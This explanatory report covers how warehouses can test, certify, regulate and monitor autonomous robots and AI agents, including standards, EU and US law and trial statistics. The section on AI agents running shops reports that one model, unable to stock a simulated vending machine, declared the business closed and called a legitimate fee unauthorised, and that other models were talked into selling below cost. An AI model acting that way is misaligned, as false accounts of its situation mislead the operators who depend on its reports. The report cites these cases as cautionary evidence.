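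The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 treats safety around people as a property of the whole application, not just the arm, because an arm that is safe when it holds a shampoo bottle may be dangerous when it holds a knife. The standard also covers cybersecurity, since an intruder who can change an arm's settings might remove its speed limit. SGS (2026), a testing company, checked access control and software updates, among other things, when it assessed a robot made by Dobot. The British standards body BSI points out that the standard doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around a building. A company that mounts a picking arm on a mobile base has to consider both what the arm might hit and whether the base could tip over while the arm is stretched out.

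All these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. They also barely cover whether the AI has chosen the right pallet.

### Humanoids and the missing standard

A humanoid robot complicates the usual design because it needs power to stay upright. Cutting the power generally leaves a wheeled robot standing still, but a two-legged robot falls over. If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about seven metres a second. A protective zone of half a metre is therefore too small, because the falling robot can hit anyone within 1.7 metres.

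A humanoid robot could crouch before it switches off, but to do that safely it needs working motors and balance control, so the software that keeps it upright becomes part of the protection. While engineers can design a forklift's brake to work without complicated software, in a humanoid they may have to show that some of that software is reliable enough to protect people, or else keep people out of the robot's reach.

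ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft open for consultation. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Novanta, a company in the working group, also describes a three-year timetable in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. It says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them.

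The lack of a finished standard doesn't make humanoids illegal. Manufacturers must still meet general machinery law, but they have no agreed test for falling, and buyers can't ask for a certificate of compliance with ISO 25785-1. A certificate for something else is a poor substitute. Evidence that a fixed arm reliably detects people doesn't show what happens when a robot loses its balance, although Mantis calls its certified arm a foundation for safe humanoids. Until there is a standard, it would be sensible to run humanoids in areas that people can't enter while the robots are standing or walking.

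Even if the draft is published in 2028, it will cover only the robot. A second part, on the robot's use in a particular workplace, will follow separately. The draft doesn't address the hazards of freezers, which matters to frozen-food warehouses, and it excludes robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. European standards bodies began adopting the text in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards institute. If the EU then officially recognises the European version, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

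### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Sellers may continue to supply machines that lawfully reached the market before that date. The duties fall mainly on manufacturers, but the law also treats a warehouse operator as the manufacturer of a truck it has altered if the original manufacturer didn't plan the change and the new risk calls for extra guards or stability measures. Installing software that raises the truck's top speed could be such a change.

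An autonomous vehicle must either work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge or detect people and obstacles nearby. The risk assessment may call for both. Where relevant, the vehicle must also have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, but the vehicle must be unable to operate when the function is inactive.

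The supervisory function is designed to let the supervisor do only three things: stop the vehicle, start it or move it to a safe position. Starting or moving it could be dangerous if she can't see what is around it, so the Regulation permits these actions only when she can see the vehicle's movement and working area, directly or through something like a camera, and its protective devices are working. If a truck halts in an aisle without cameras, somebody has to walk there.

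This is compatible with independent mode, because the forklift can make its thirty moves a night without approval or live monitoring, provided that the function is active and alerts can reach a supervisor. But the provision sets no response time and no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, so a company could formally comply while making one person responsible for far too many trucks. Elsewhere, the Regulation directs manufacturers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, which is consistent with the evidence that people do such monitoring badly.

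The Regulation has stricter rules for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If a forklift relies on a camera and a learning model to detect people, and the model keeps adjusting itself on site, an independent body must assess that system before the truck goes on sale. For an ordinary laser scanner, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself if it fully applies recognised European standards. A route planner doesn't need independent assessment merely because it learns, since the rule covers only systems that ensure safety functions.

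A self-evolving control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and many models learn from data at the factory but stop changing before the truck is sold. A manufacturer might argue that such a model is no longer evolving, but that argument is more about wording than danger, because a model that never changes can still fail to recognise a person in an unfamiliar rain cape. Industry associations asked to postpone independent assessment until at least 24 months after official guidance on the subject is final. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed the request.

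### How the 2026 Omnibus changed the AI Act's role

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would have added its own requirements for AI used as a safety component in machinery. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) moves the Machinery Regulation to a list of product laws to which only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

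KAN, a German occupational safety body, explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that a manufacturer of driverless forklifts will therefore find its AI requirements in one law, the Machinery Regulation. The regulation's own rules on self-evolving systems will apply from January 2027, but the additions based on the AI Act, such as those on training data and human oversight, may not arrive until August 2028, which would leave a gap of about 18 months.

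The campaign group EDRi had urged lawmakers to reject the deal. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* objects that the deal pushes AI in machinery away from the AI Act's general rules and towards industry-specific ones. The amending law requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so the strength of the objection will depend on what the Commission writes.

The Omnibus also clarifies which systems count as safety components under the AI Act. AI used only for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or quality control doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Whether software that plans forklift routes counts may depend on how the truck avoids people. If a separate safety function stops the truck for people whatever route the planner chooses, the manufacturer has a good argument that a planning error alone endangers nobody. That argument fails if the truck relies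 on the planner to keep it away from people. This is only a plausible reading of a new text, but it would give manufacturers a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep route planning separate from the safety function.

### Decisions about workers

Software can also harm a worker without moving anything, for example by recommending her dismissal. The AI Act covers this under a separate category, which isn't affected by the change in how machinery is regulated. It classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits.

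Staffing software of the kind Amazon is testing could fall inside or outside this category, depending on the data it uses. A program that recommends moving any five people from packing to sorting doesn't allocate tasks by personal traits. If it uses each worker's speed and medical restrictions to choose which five, it probably does. The software might then assign people better, but the company would take on more legal duties.

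The law divides those duties between the seller and the employer. The seller must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, and override or stop it. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system. A shift manager who has to ask an engineer to switch off a staffing recommendation may not have the authority the law requires.

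The Omnibus postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, and so are further copies of the same model. A company could therefore install older staffing software in 2029 without taking on the new duties, although public authorities must make their own high-risk systems comply by August 2030.

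Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a job clearly counts as such an effect. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company whose credit scores banks used when deciding on loans. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an employer might not escape the rule by having a manager approve every dismissal that the software suggests.

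California's 2026 law against firing decisions made by AI alone addresses the same problem. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar aim, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. How much such a rule protects workers depends on what the human reviewer adds. If software flags 40 slow pickers and a manager has one hour to decide whom to fire, she has 90 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a score but not to discover that one picker had a faulty scanner all week. To review each case properly, she would need the underlying records, the worker's explanation, enough time to consider them, and the power to reject the software's recommendation.

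### What US safety law leaves open

The federal safety agency OSHA has no standard specifically for warehouse robots. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA also has rules on guarding dangerous machine parts, locking off the power before maintenance, and forklifts. These rules apply to a robotic arm or a driverless truck where they fit, but OSHA wrote the forklift rules mainly for trucks with drivers, and much of their detail covers driver training.

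Federal rules therefore don't specify how far ahead a mobile robot must detect a person, which performance level its brakes need or how many robots one supervisor may oversee. R15.08 and the ISO standards cover some of these points. OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard, but an employer doesn't break federal law merely by departing from one. A company that ignores the standards may find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

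The law also leaves a gap on the pace of work. OSHA issued a general standard on strains and repetitive injuries in 2000, but Congress overturned it the next year. Some states have gone further. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing about their quotas, and has prohibited quotas that prevent them from taking meal and rest breaks or using the toilet. These rules limit one effect of software that sets the pace, but pickers can still strain their shoulders meeting a quota that leaves time for every break.

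A US warehouse operator can fill part of the gap by contract. It can require the seller to meet R15.08-1 and the integrator to meet R15.08-2, and ask for a list of the safety functions with the performance level of each. Before accepting the trucks, it should also have the integrator demonstrate the stopping distance on the site's floor with the heaviest permitted load.

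## How much evidence is enough before a system acts alone?

An integrator can demonstrate a forklift's stopping distance in an afternoon, but measuring how often software makes bad decisions takes much longer. A system that gets one decision in 100 wrong has a 60% chance of getting its first 50 right. The rarer mistakes have to be, the more trials a company needs, and the result means little unless the company has agreed beforehand what counts as a mistake.

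### What to settle before the trial

Suppose a robotic arm receives 1,000 requests. It completes 900 alone and 60 more after a remote worker shows it where to grip, and it fails at 40. The company can report three different success rates.

| How the company treats the 60 rescued picks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Counts them as failures to work alone | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| Leaves them out | 900 ÷ 940 = 95.7% |
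| Counts them as successes | 960 ÷ 1,000 = 96% |

If the company wants to run the arm at night without remote workers, it needs the 90% success rate, which counts rescued picks as failures. Leaving those picks out lowers the apparent failure rate from 10% to 4.3%, because it removes some of the hardest picks from the test. Amazon's Vulcan robot similarly had a much lower success rate for all requests than for the ones it attempted. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, gives the example of a laboratory robot that stays switched on all shift but has poor autonomous productivity because a person repeatedly has to rescue its samples.

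Someone must also be able to recognise a failure without relying on the robot's own software. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes simulated tests in which five of the 200 scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful, so a control program that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The researchers dropped those five scenes and watched the recording of every claimed success. A warehouse operator could have a worker watch recordings of a random sample of picks.

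The unit used to measure performance also matters. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), a robot had to empty a bin of 30 bags by packing them one at a time. The researchers allowed one minute for each bag, then removed the bag whether or not the robot had packed it. This is a fair test of single attempts, but on an unattended shift a dropped bag stays where it fell and may spoil the next attempt. Some attempts also contained several errors, so a count of errors would differ from a count of failed attempts.

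A trial needs a separate definition of human help. *Habilis-β* (2026), which reports one-hour runs by a humanoid robot, counts an intervention whenever an operator has to stop the robot or it runs out of time for its task. In a warehouse, the count should also include informal help from packers and cleaners, because they may not be there at night.

A company must test a system under the same operating limits that will apply when it acts alone. A trial with boxed goods on the day shift isn't evidence enough to let a robot arm pick refill pouches at night. The company should also set the software version and the number of trials in advance.

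### The zero-failure test

The simplest test asks a system to complete a set number of trials without a single failure. Let p be the failure rate that the company wants to rule out. A system that fails at that rate succeeds in any one trial with probability 1 − p, and in n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants such a system to have little chance of passing. If C is the confidence it requires, that chance must be no more than 1 − C, so

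(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that failures are below 1 in 1,000, the company needs 2,995 trials without a failure (ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, rounded up).

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure, 95% confidence | Trials without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
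| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, the number of failure-free trials needed (n) is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out (p). The formula also gives the approximate failure rate that a run of failure-free trials can't rule out. Another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), calculates that a system with no failures in 20 trials could still have a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and one with none in 50 trials a rate as high as 5.8%. A seller's demonstration of 20 perfect picks therefore doesn't rule out a robot arm that fails about one pick in seven.

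The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the test only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a particular system that passed has a lower failure rate, or the probability that a single pick will succeed, which is what a robot's confidence score estimates.

If the arm fails once in 2,995 trials, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it would have needed 4,742 trials with one failure, or about 6,300 with two.

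A good system can fail a zero-failure test. An arm that averages one failure in 10,000 picks has a tenth of the failure rate the company allows, but it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. If the company plans 4,742 trials and allows one failure, the same arm passes 92% of the time. The longer test costs more but is less likely to reject equipment that works.

The company must choose between these tests before it starts. If it restarts the count after every failed test, a system that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A failure with an obvious cause, such as a split suction cup, should still count, because suction cups will split in normal operation too. The exception is when the company changes something to prevent that failure, but it should then start a new test because the system has changed.

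Some statistical methods allow a test to stop early. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents one for comparing robot control programs, and it works with graded scores as well as pass-or-fail results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, cites a case in which 18 trials with graded scores were enough to establish a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. Such methods are useful for deciding whether a new version picks better than the old one, but showing that a failure is rare still takes thousands of trials.

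### When 3,000 trials are worth only 100

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the work the system will do, and that nothing important changes.

Suppose software makes 30 pallet moves a night and completes 3,000 without a mistake. If the main danger is an outdated map that spoils a whole night's moves, the company has observed only 100 nights. That is enough to show that fewer than 3% of nights are bad, but not to rule out one bad night in 100. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks for robots, has the same problem because each job depends on how the previous ones left the site. Treating every job as a separate trial would make the results look more certain than they are, so the paper recommends counting whole runs or allowing for the dependence between jobs.

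Goods raise a similar problem. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a claim about objects a robot has never handled should rest on the number of different objects in the test, not the number of attempts. If an arm picks 30 products 100 times each without a failure, it could still fail on up to 9.5% of other products. If it makes the same 3,000 picks with 100 products, 30 times each, the figure falls to 3%. The company should draw those products at random from everything the arm will handle, because a seller who chooses them may leave out hard-to-pick items such as pouches.

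If the supplier updates the software after 2,000 successful trials, only the remaining 995 directly test the new version. On their own, they can rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 330, but they are too few to rule out 1 in 1,000. The company could keep the earlier results if the update changed only the colour of a button, but somebody has to check that it changed nothing else.

### Three million hours

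For dangerous events, companies usually count hours instead of trials, because a truck is exposed to people the whole time it runs. If an event occurs at random r times an hour on average, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). Setting this chance to 5% gives

T = −ln(0.05) ÷ r, or about 3 ÷ r

To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once per million operating hours, a company needs about 3 million hours without one. If it has 100 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year, this takes five years. A single event would raise the requirement to about 4.74 million hours and add nearly three years. By then the company would probably have replaced the robots, and its workers would have spent those years sharing the aisles with machines not yet shown to be safe.

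Engineers therefore rely on design analysis and component data as well as trials. Suppose a truck has two separate brake circuits, either of which can stop it, and each fails dangerously once per 100,000 hours. A manufacturer can support that rate with 300,000 failure-free hours of testing, such as 50 units running for 6,000 hours each. Suppose also that the truck checks both circuits after every 24 hours of running and won't move if either has failed. If the failures are independent, both circuits will fail between the same two checks only about once in 400 million hours.

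That figure is too optimistic because one fault may disable both circuits. If 2% of failures disable both, perhaps because water gets into a shared connector, the truck loses its brakes about once in 5 million hours. That rate is still within the range for performance level d, but nearly all the remaining danger comes from shared faults. Engineers look for these by examining the design, for example by checking whether both circuits use the same connector, power supply or software.

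Trials are still necessary because the calculation doesn't cover whether the brakes are strong enough or the scanner points at the right part of the aisle. A few dozen stops on a wet floor with a full load can reveal such mistakes, though they can't show that a relay will last ten years.

### What acceptance tests leave out

Buyers of automated storage have long used acceptance tests before they take over an installation. FEM 9.222, a 1989 rule from the European Materials Handling Federation, deals with the acceptance and availability of installations with storage and retrieval machines, the cranes that run between tall racks. Availability is the share of the required time in which the equipment is able to work:

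Availability = (required time − downtime) ÷ required time

The buyer and seller have to agree which stoppages count. If a crane stops because the warehouse sent it a broken pallet, the seller will not want that counted against the crane. They also have to agree whether the availability figure covers one crane or the whole route. If a pallet needs a crane, a lift and a conveyor, each independently available 99% of the time, all three will be ready together only about 97% of the time. The figure falls quickly as steps are added. *Physical AI* gives the example of 50 independent steps that each succeed 98% of the time. All 50 succeed together only about 36% of the time.

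A machine can have high availability and still need frequent help. In a 16-hour day, one nine-minute stop and 27 stops of 20 seconds both give an availability of just over 99%. The single stop may need one technician, while the 27 short stops need somebody close by all day. A crane can also have perfect availability while putting pallets in the wrong locations. A company that buys an automated store with AI planning should therefore keep the availability test and also test the system's decisions.

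### Amazon's 100,000 stowing attempts

Few companies that publish results from working warehouses say clearly how many attempts the results cover. Amazon does in its paper on a robot that puts items into fabric compartments. People checked the outcome of each of 100,000 attempts, although the robot's software had already labelled most of the drops and failed insertions. Drops were the most common fault, but people also found 244 cases in which the robot damaged something and 819 other faults, such as items sticking out of a compartment.

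The overall success rate of 85.9% combines easy and difficult placements. Hudson and colleagues report that the robot succeeded in 90.7% of attempts when it placed an item directly into free space or on a stack, but in 66.7% when it first had to push other items aside. A site with fuller shelves would probably see a lower overall success rate with the same robot.

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, close to the 243 for people working on the same floor. At that speed and success rate, a robot would make about 261 attempts an hour, and 4.8% of them would leave a fault for somebody to fix. That is 12 or 13 faults an hour, about one every five minutes, or about 250 in a 20-hour day. The estimate is rough because the speed and the fault rate may come from slightly different periods.

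The success rate would rise to 94.7% if we left out the 9.3% of attempts in which the robot kept hold of the item. That figure is a reasonable measure of what happens once an item leaves the gripper, but not of how much work the robot gets done. Hudson and colleagues conclude that Amazon must concentrate on reducing drops and damage as it expands the system.

Before the robot starts, a worker also takes each item out of its container, checks it for damage and decides whether it is suitable for the robot. One worker can feed three robots. The robots don't handle liquids, so the shampoo would go to a person. These results support letting the robot choose and carry out its own movements with selected goods, but they don't support running the area without staff.

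When Amazon compared two ways of matching items to compartments, it randomly assigned a method to each shelf unit arriving at the robot, rather than to each item. This was sensible because items on one shelf share its crowding and elastic bands, so they aren't independent. The older method averaged 307.6 items an hour over 695 shelf units, and a learned one averaged 326 over 227.

### Long robot runs in 2026

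In May 2026 the robotics company Figure broadcast its humanoid robots sorting parcels at its own site in California. Fox News reports that Figure had planned to stop after eight hours. According to Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026), the company eventually reported that the robots had sorted about 249,560 packages in more than 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds.

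TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, claimed "zero failures" after the first day. His claim makes most sense if a failure means that the whole station stopped, because some picks failed and no robot worked throughout. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* describes robots that misjudged their grip or dropped bags, then tried again. VnEconomy's *Robot hình người tự phân loại 65.000 bưu kiện* says that each robot handed over to another after three or four hours as its battery ran down, and that a robot with a fault could also leave and be replaced.

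Observers also disagreed about the quality of the work. techAU saw every parcel leave with its label correctly facing down. But Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, citing Business Insider, reports that the roboticist Ayanna Howard saw some barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off the line. techAU and Howard may have watched different hours. A barcode reader under the belt and a published log would have settled the question.

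The conveyor carried the sorted parcels back to the start, so the robots handled the same ones repeatedly. That makes the run a good endurance test, but its 249,560 placements are weak evidence of how the robots would handle unfamiliar packaging. The run was also far too short to demonstrate safety. Even 200 hours without a dangerous event rule out only rates above one in 67 hours, and a company would need 15,000 times as many hours to rule out rates above one in a million hours. During the broadcast, a member of staff walked within a robot's reach to attach a name tag. That single harmless encounter is consistent with a rate of harm as high as 95%.

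Results from customers' sites are more relevant, but the published figures often omit failures. VnEconomy repeats Figure's claim that an earlier model worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory and handled over 90,000 parts. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives a company-reported figure of 100,000 containers moved by Digit, a humanoid warehouse robot, and notes that factories have not disclosed how often people intervened. Without that number, a buyer can't tell whether people intervened ten times or 10,000 times while Digit moved those containers.

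Academic tests tend to be smaller but more open about failures. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) summarises work by Schulze and colleagues on a wheeled robot that opened doors and took lifts to make deliveries in a care home and a university building. It completed 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80% of 40 at the other. With only 40 runs, the true success rate at the second site could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. Schulze and colleagues were also testing their own system. In an independent test, somebody outside the company would choose the goods, count the interventions and publish every failure, and none of these runs met all of those conditions.

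### AI agents that run small shops

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests AI agents on a business that resembles a very small warehouse. Each agent runs one simulated vending machine, which it must keep stocked while paying a daily fee of $2. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and then complained that the daily fee was an unauthorised charge. The model is old by now, but the episode shows why an agent shouldn't be judged by its average result alone.

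In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a real shop in its San Francisco office. The model in this test, Project Vend, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money in its first month, partly because the model sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to people who asked. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools for tracking stock and costs had mostly made a profit, although staff could still talk them into bad deals. Anthropic was testing its own models, but the test included real customers who tried to take advantage of them.

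Recent models have faced a harder simulation. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five models 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 simulated days. Orders took about three days to arrive, and each restocking visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. Each model ran the business three times, and all 15 runs ended with more money than they started with.

A simple program that followed fixed stock-control rules finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat that program in all three runs, while the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 and never beat it. A company that checked only for a profit would have accepted all five models. Even for GPT-6.1 Sol, three wins out of three leave up to a 63% chance that another run would fall short of the program's result, if each run is treated as a trial.

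The agents also made mistakes that would matter in a warehouse. In one run, Kimi K3 planned 49 restocking actions based on the warehouse's total stock of 4,701 units, but the simulator rejected all of them because those particular products were out of stock. GLM-5.3-Flash requested four units of a product when only three remained, corrected itself, and made the same four impossible requests five days later. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted very little stock, but some of its machines stood empty, on average 25% of the time. An agent can therefore score well on waste by ordering too little.

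Good results in these shops are a reason to start a warehouse trial, but they don't replace one, because running a warehouse differs in several ways. A shop's profit on crisps can make up for its loss on metal cubes, but a thousand correct orders don't make up for sending a patient the wrong medicine. The simulated agents had accurate stock records and were the only ones moving goods, while a warehouse agent works with some wrong records and shares the building with drivers, pickers and other software. Its mistakes can also injure people, which can't happen in a simulation.

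### Five gates for a replenishment agent

Suppose a warehouse operator wants an agent to decide when to bring cartons down from the high racks and how many to bring. The agent will make about 200 decisions a day. The operator counts a decision as a mistake if a picker finds an empty shelf while cartons are still available above it, or if the cartons that arrive are the wrong product or don't fit. It wants a mistake rate below 1%. The warehouse management system blocks anything outside the operating limits. The table gives an invented plan.

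| Stage | What happens | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent works through 20 simulated months, some with late lorries, promotions or wrong stock counts | It makes fewer mistakes than the present reordering rule in at least 15 of the 20 |
| Shadow mode | For four weeks, the software records the agent's decisions while a planner's decisions go ahead | A check of 299 random decisions against later sales finds no mistakes |
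| Approval of each action | For two weeks, a supervisor approves, changes or rejects each of 2,800 proposals | At most 19 mistakes, including those she prevents, and she catches at least 16 of 20 planted ones |
| Limited release | For four weeks, the agent acts alone on 50 products, with at most six cartons a time, and people review the records | At most one mistake in 560 decisions |
| Wider release | The company adds products in steps, and one step includes a major promotion | At most 19 mistakes in 2,800 decisions at each step, and never more than five in a day |

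If the agent were no better than the present rule, it would win at least 15 of the 20 simulated months only about 2% of the time. But a simulation includes only what its designers put in. Shi and colleagues built theirs from records of more than 220,000 sales at 99 machines. It predicted total later sales to within 0.7%, but its errors for individual machines in individual weeks added up to 47% of sales. They did not check how well it predicted customers' reactions to price or weather. A replenishment simulation could likewise predict a month's total accurately but fail to predict that a shelf will run empty on a particular day.

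Records of real operations can supplement the simulation. In *Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics*, Klein and Jeong (2026) published data on 1,382 jobs that mobile robots carried out in a laboratory over nine eight-hour shifts, and they suggest testing AI agents on such records. The company could give the agent last year's data and compare its decisions with the planner's. However, as with overrides, the records can't show what would have happened after a different decision.

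Shadow mode has the same limitation, although it uses live data. Suppose shampoo sells six cartons a day, but the agent keeps proposing four. The planner brings down six, so the shelf is full again each morning and the agent's error never builds up. If the agent were in charge and the shelf held four spare cartons, they would be gone after two days, and pickers would find an empty shelf on the third. The agent might notice the falling stock and correct itself, but shadow mode can't show whether it would. It also can't show how the site would react if the agent requested 60 forklift trips at eight in the morning with only three drivers on duty.

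Once the supervisor starts approving proposals, the agent's decisions affect the shelves and the drivers. But she also prevents some of its mistakes, so the company has to count every proposal she rightly rejects or corrects as a mistake. The agent is allowed 19 mistakes rather than 28, because an agent with a true error rate of 1% would often make fewer than 28 by luck.

To test the supervisor, the company mixes 20 deliberately wrong proposals with the agent's real ones, and the software blocks the planted ones even if she approves them. If she catches only 12 of the 20, or 60%, she probably caught about the same share of the agent's real mistakes. The 15 she rejected would then come from a total of about 25, and the agent shouldn't pass. Some of the ten or so she missed would show up as empty shelves, but a carton of the wrong product might go unnoticed for weeks. This stage still can't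 show what the agent does when nobody reviews its decisions before a forklift carries them out.

Limited release does show that, at a scale where a mistake does little harm. The company should choose the 50 products at random from its ordinary goods, because a list of steady sellers would make the agent look better than it is. An agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions would pass the trial about 89% of the time, but one that makes five in 1,000 would pass only 23% of the time. Four weeks with 50 products can't show how the agent would perform during a promotion across the whole building, or whether staff will keep checking the records carefully once the trial is over.

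If the agent fails a gate and engineers change it, the agent should go back to the earliest stage the change could affect. A new limit on carton numbers might need only another fortnight of approvals, while an agent with a new language model should start again in simulation.

Wider release exposes the agent to more products, busier days and more staff, but it can't rule out events too rare to be likely to appear in the decisions made so far. After a full year without a disaster, the agent would have made 73,000 decisions, enough to show only that disasters occur less than about once in 24,000 decisions. At 200 decisions a day, that could still mean three a year. The company therefore has to keep the caps on quantities after the last gate and monitor the agent for as long as it acts alone.

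## When should a system lose permission to act alone?

A picking arm that passed every trial in March may be unfit to work alone by November, even if its software hasn't changed. The trials covered that spring's goods, staff, equipment and aisles, all of which change. The company has to decide in advance which changes end a system's permission to act alone, how to detect changes that nobody announces, and who will do the system's work when it loses permission.

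### Why past evidence expires

The company makes some of these changes itself, so it can act before they take effect. Others, such as wear, build up slowly, and the company can detect them only by measuring. The table lists suggestions for what to watch and how to respond.

| What changes | Measurement likely to show it first | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new product arrives | Failures in that product's first 50 picks | Spot check; people take over that product if it does badly |
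| A seasonal peak begins | Waiting time for human help | Spot check; a repeat trial if the original one included no peak |
| Staff move racks or close an aisle | Differences between the map and what the vehicles detect | Immediate return to supervision there, with approval of each move |
| A gripper wears out | Retries and suction pressure, compared with neighbouring arms | Spot check by a technician |
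| The seller updates the software | Decisions that differ when old and new versions replay the same cases | Repeat trial of whatever the update could affect |
| Engineers retrain the model | Failures for each product in a fixed set of test cases | Return to supervision until the model passes a repeat trial |

The overall failure rate is often slow to show a problem. Suppose an arm fails on 40% of its picks of a refill pouch and 1% of its picks of everything else. If the pouch makes up 1% of all picks, it raises the overall rate from 1% to only about 1.4%, but a separate record for the pouch would show about 20 failures in its first 50 picks. The failure rate also doesn't measure how long the arm waits for help. During a peak, it may grip as well as ever while its requests go unanswered for ten minutes.

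A retrained model can improve on average and still get worse at something important. Its failure rate might fall from 1% to 0.9% overall but rise from 0.5% to 3% for glass perfume bottles. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for managing AI agents that write software, would replay earlier tests, for example after a model upgrade, and automatically demote an agent if a result crossed its limit. Replaying old cases also works for a warehouse model, as long as the company adds new ones as its goods change.

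### Catching a drift from 1% to 2%

Suppose a picking cell normally fails in 1% of picks, and a worn gripper raises that to 2%. The cell makes 9,600 picks in a 16-hour day, so failures rise from about 96 a day to about 192. If sensors caught every failure, an alarm set at 130 failures a day would almost certainly sound on the first day at the higher rate.

But the sensors may miss a wrong item or a crushed box, so a worker checks recordings of 200 random picks a day, which takes about 17 minutes at five seconds each. She should find about two failures a day at the old rate and four at the new one, but chance variation in the daily counts can easily hide that difference.

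A fixed daily alarm might sound when she finds seven or more failures. It treats each day separately, so a week of fives and sixes never sets it off. A cumulative-sum chart carries the evidence forward. The version that *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes for monitoring surgeons gives every outcome a score, based on how much likelier that outcome is at the bad rate than at the normal one. With rates of 2% and 1%, the scores are

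Failure: ln(0.02 ÷ 0.01) = +0.693

Success: ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99) = −0.0102

About 68 successes therefore cancel one failure. For a daily sample of 200, this is close to a simpler rule, which the worker can apply on paper:

New score = old score + today's failures − 3, but never below zero

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 6. Suppose she finds 3, 5, 2, 6, 4 and 5 failures on six successive days. The score goes 0, 2, 1, 4, 5, 7, so the alarm sounds on the sixth day, even though no day had seven failures.

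The table gives the average results if picks are independent and the score starts at zero.

| Rule | Time between false alarms at 1% | Delay if the rate becomes 2% | Delay if the rate becomes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or more failures in a day | 233 days | 9.2 days | 1.1 days |
| Six or more failures in a day | 62 days | 4.7 days | 1.1 days |
| Cumulative sum reaches 6 | 435 days | 6.2 days | 1.3 days |

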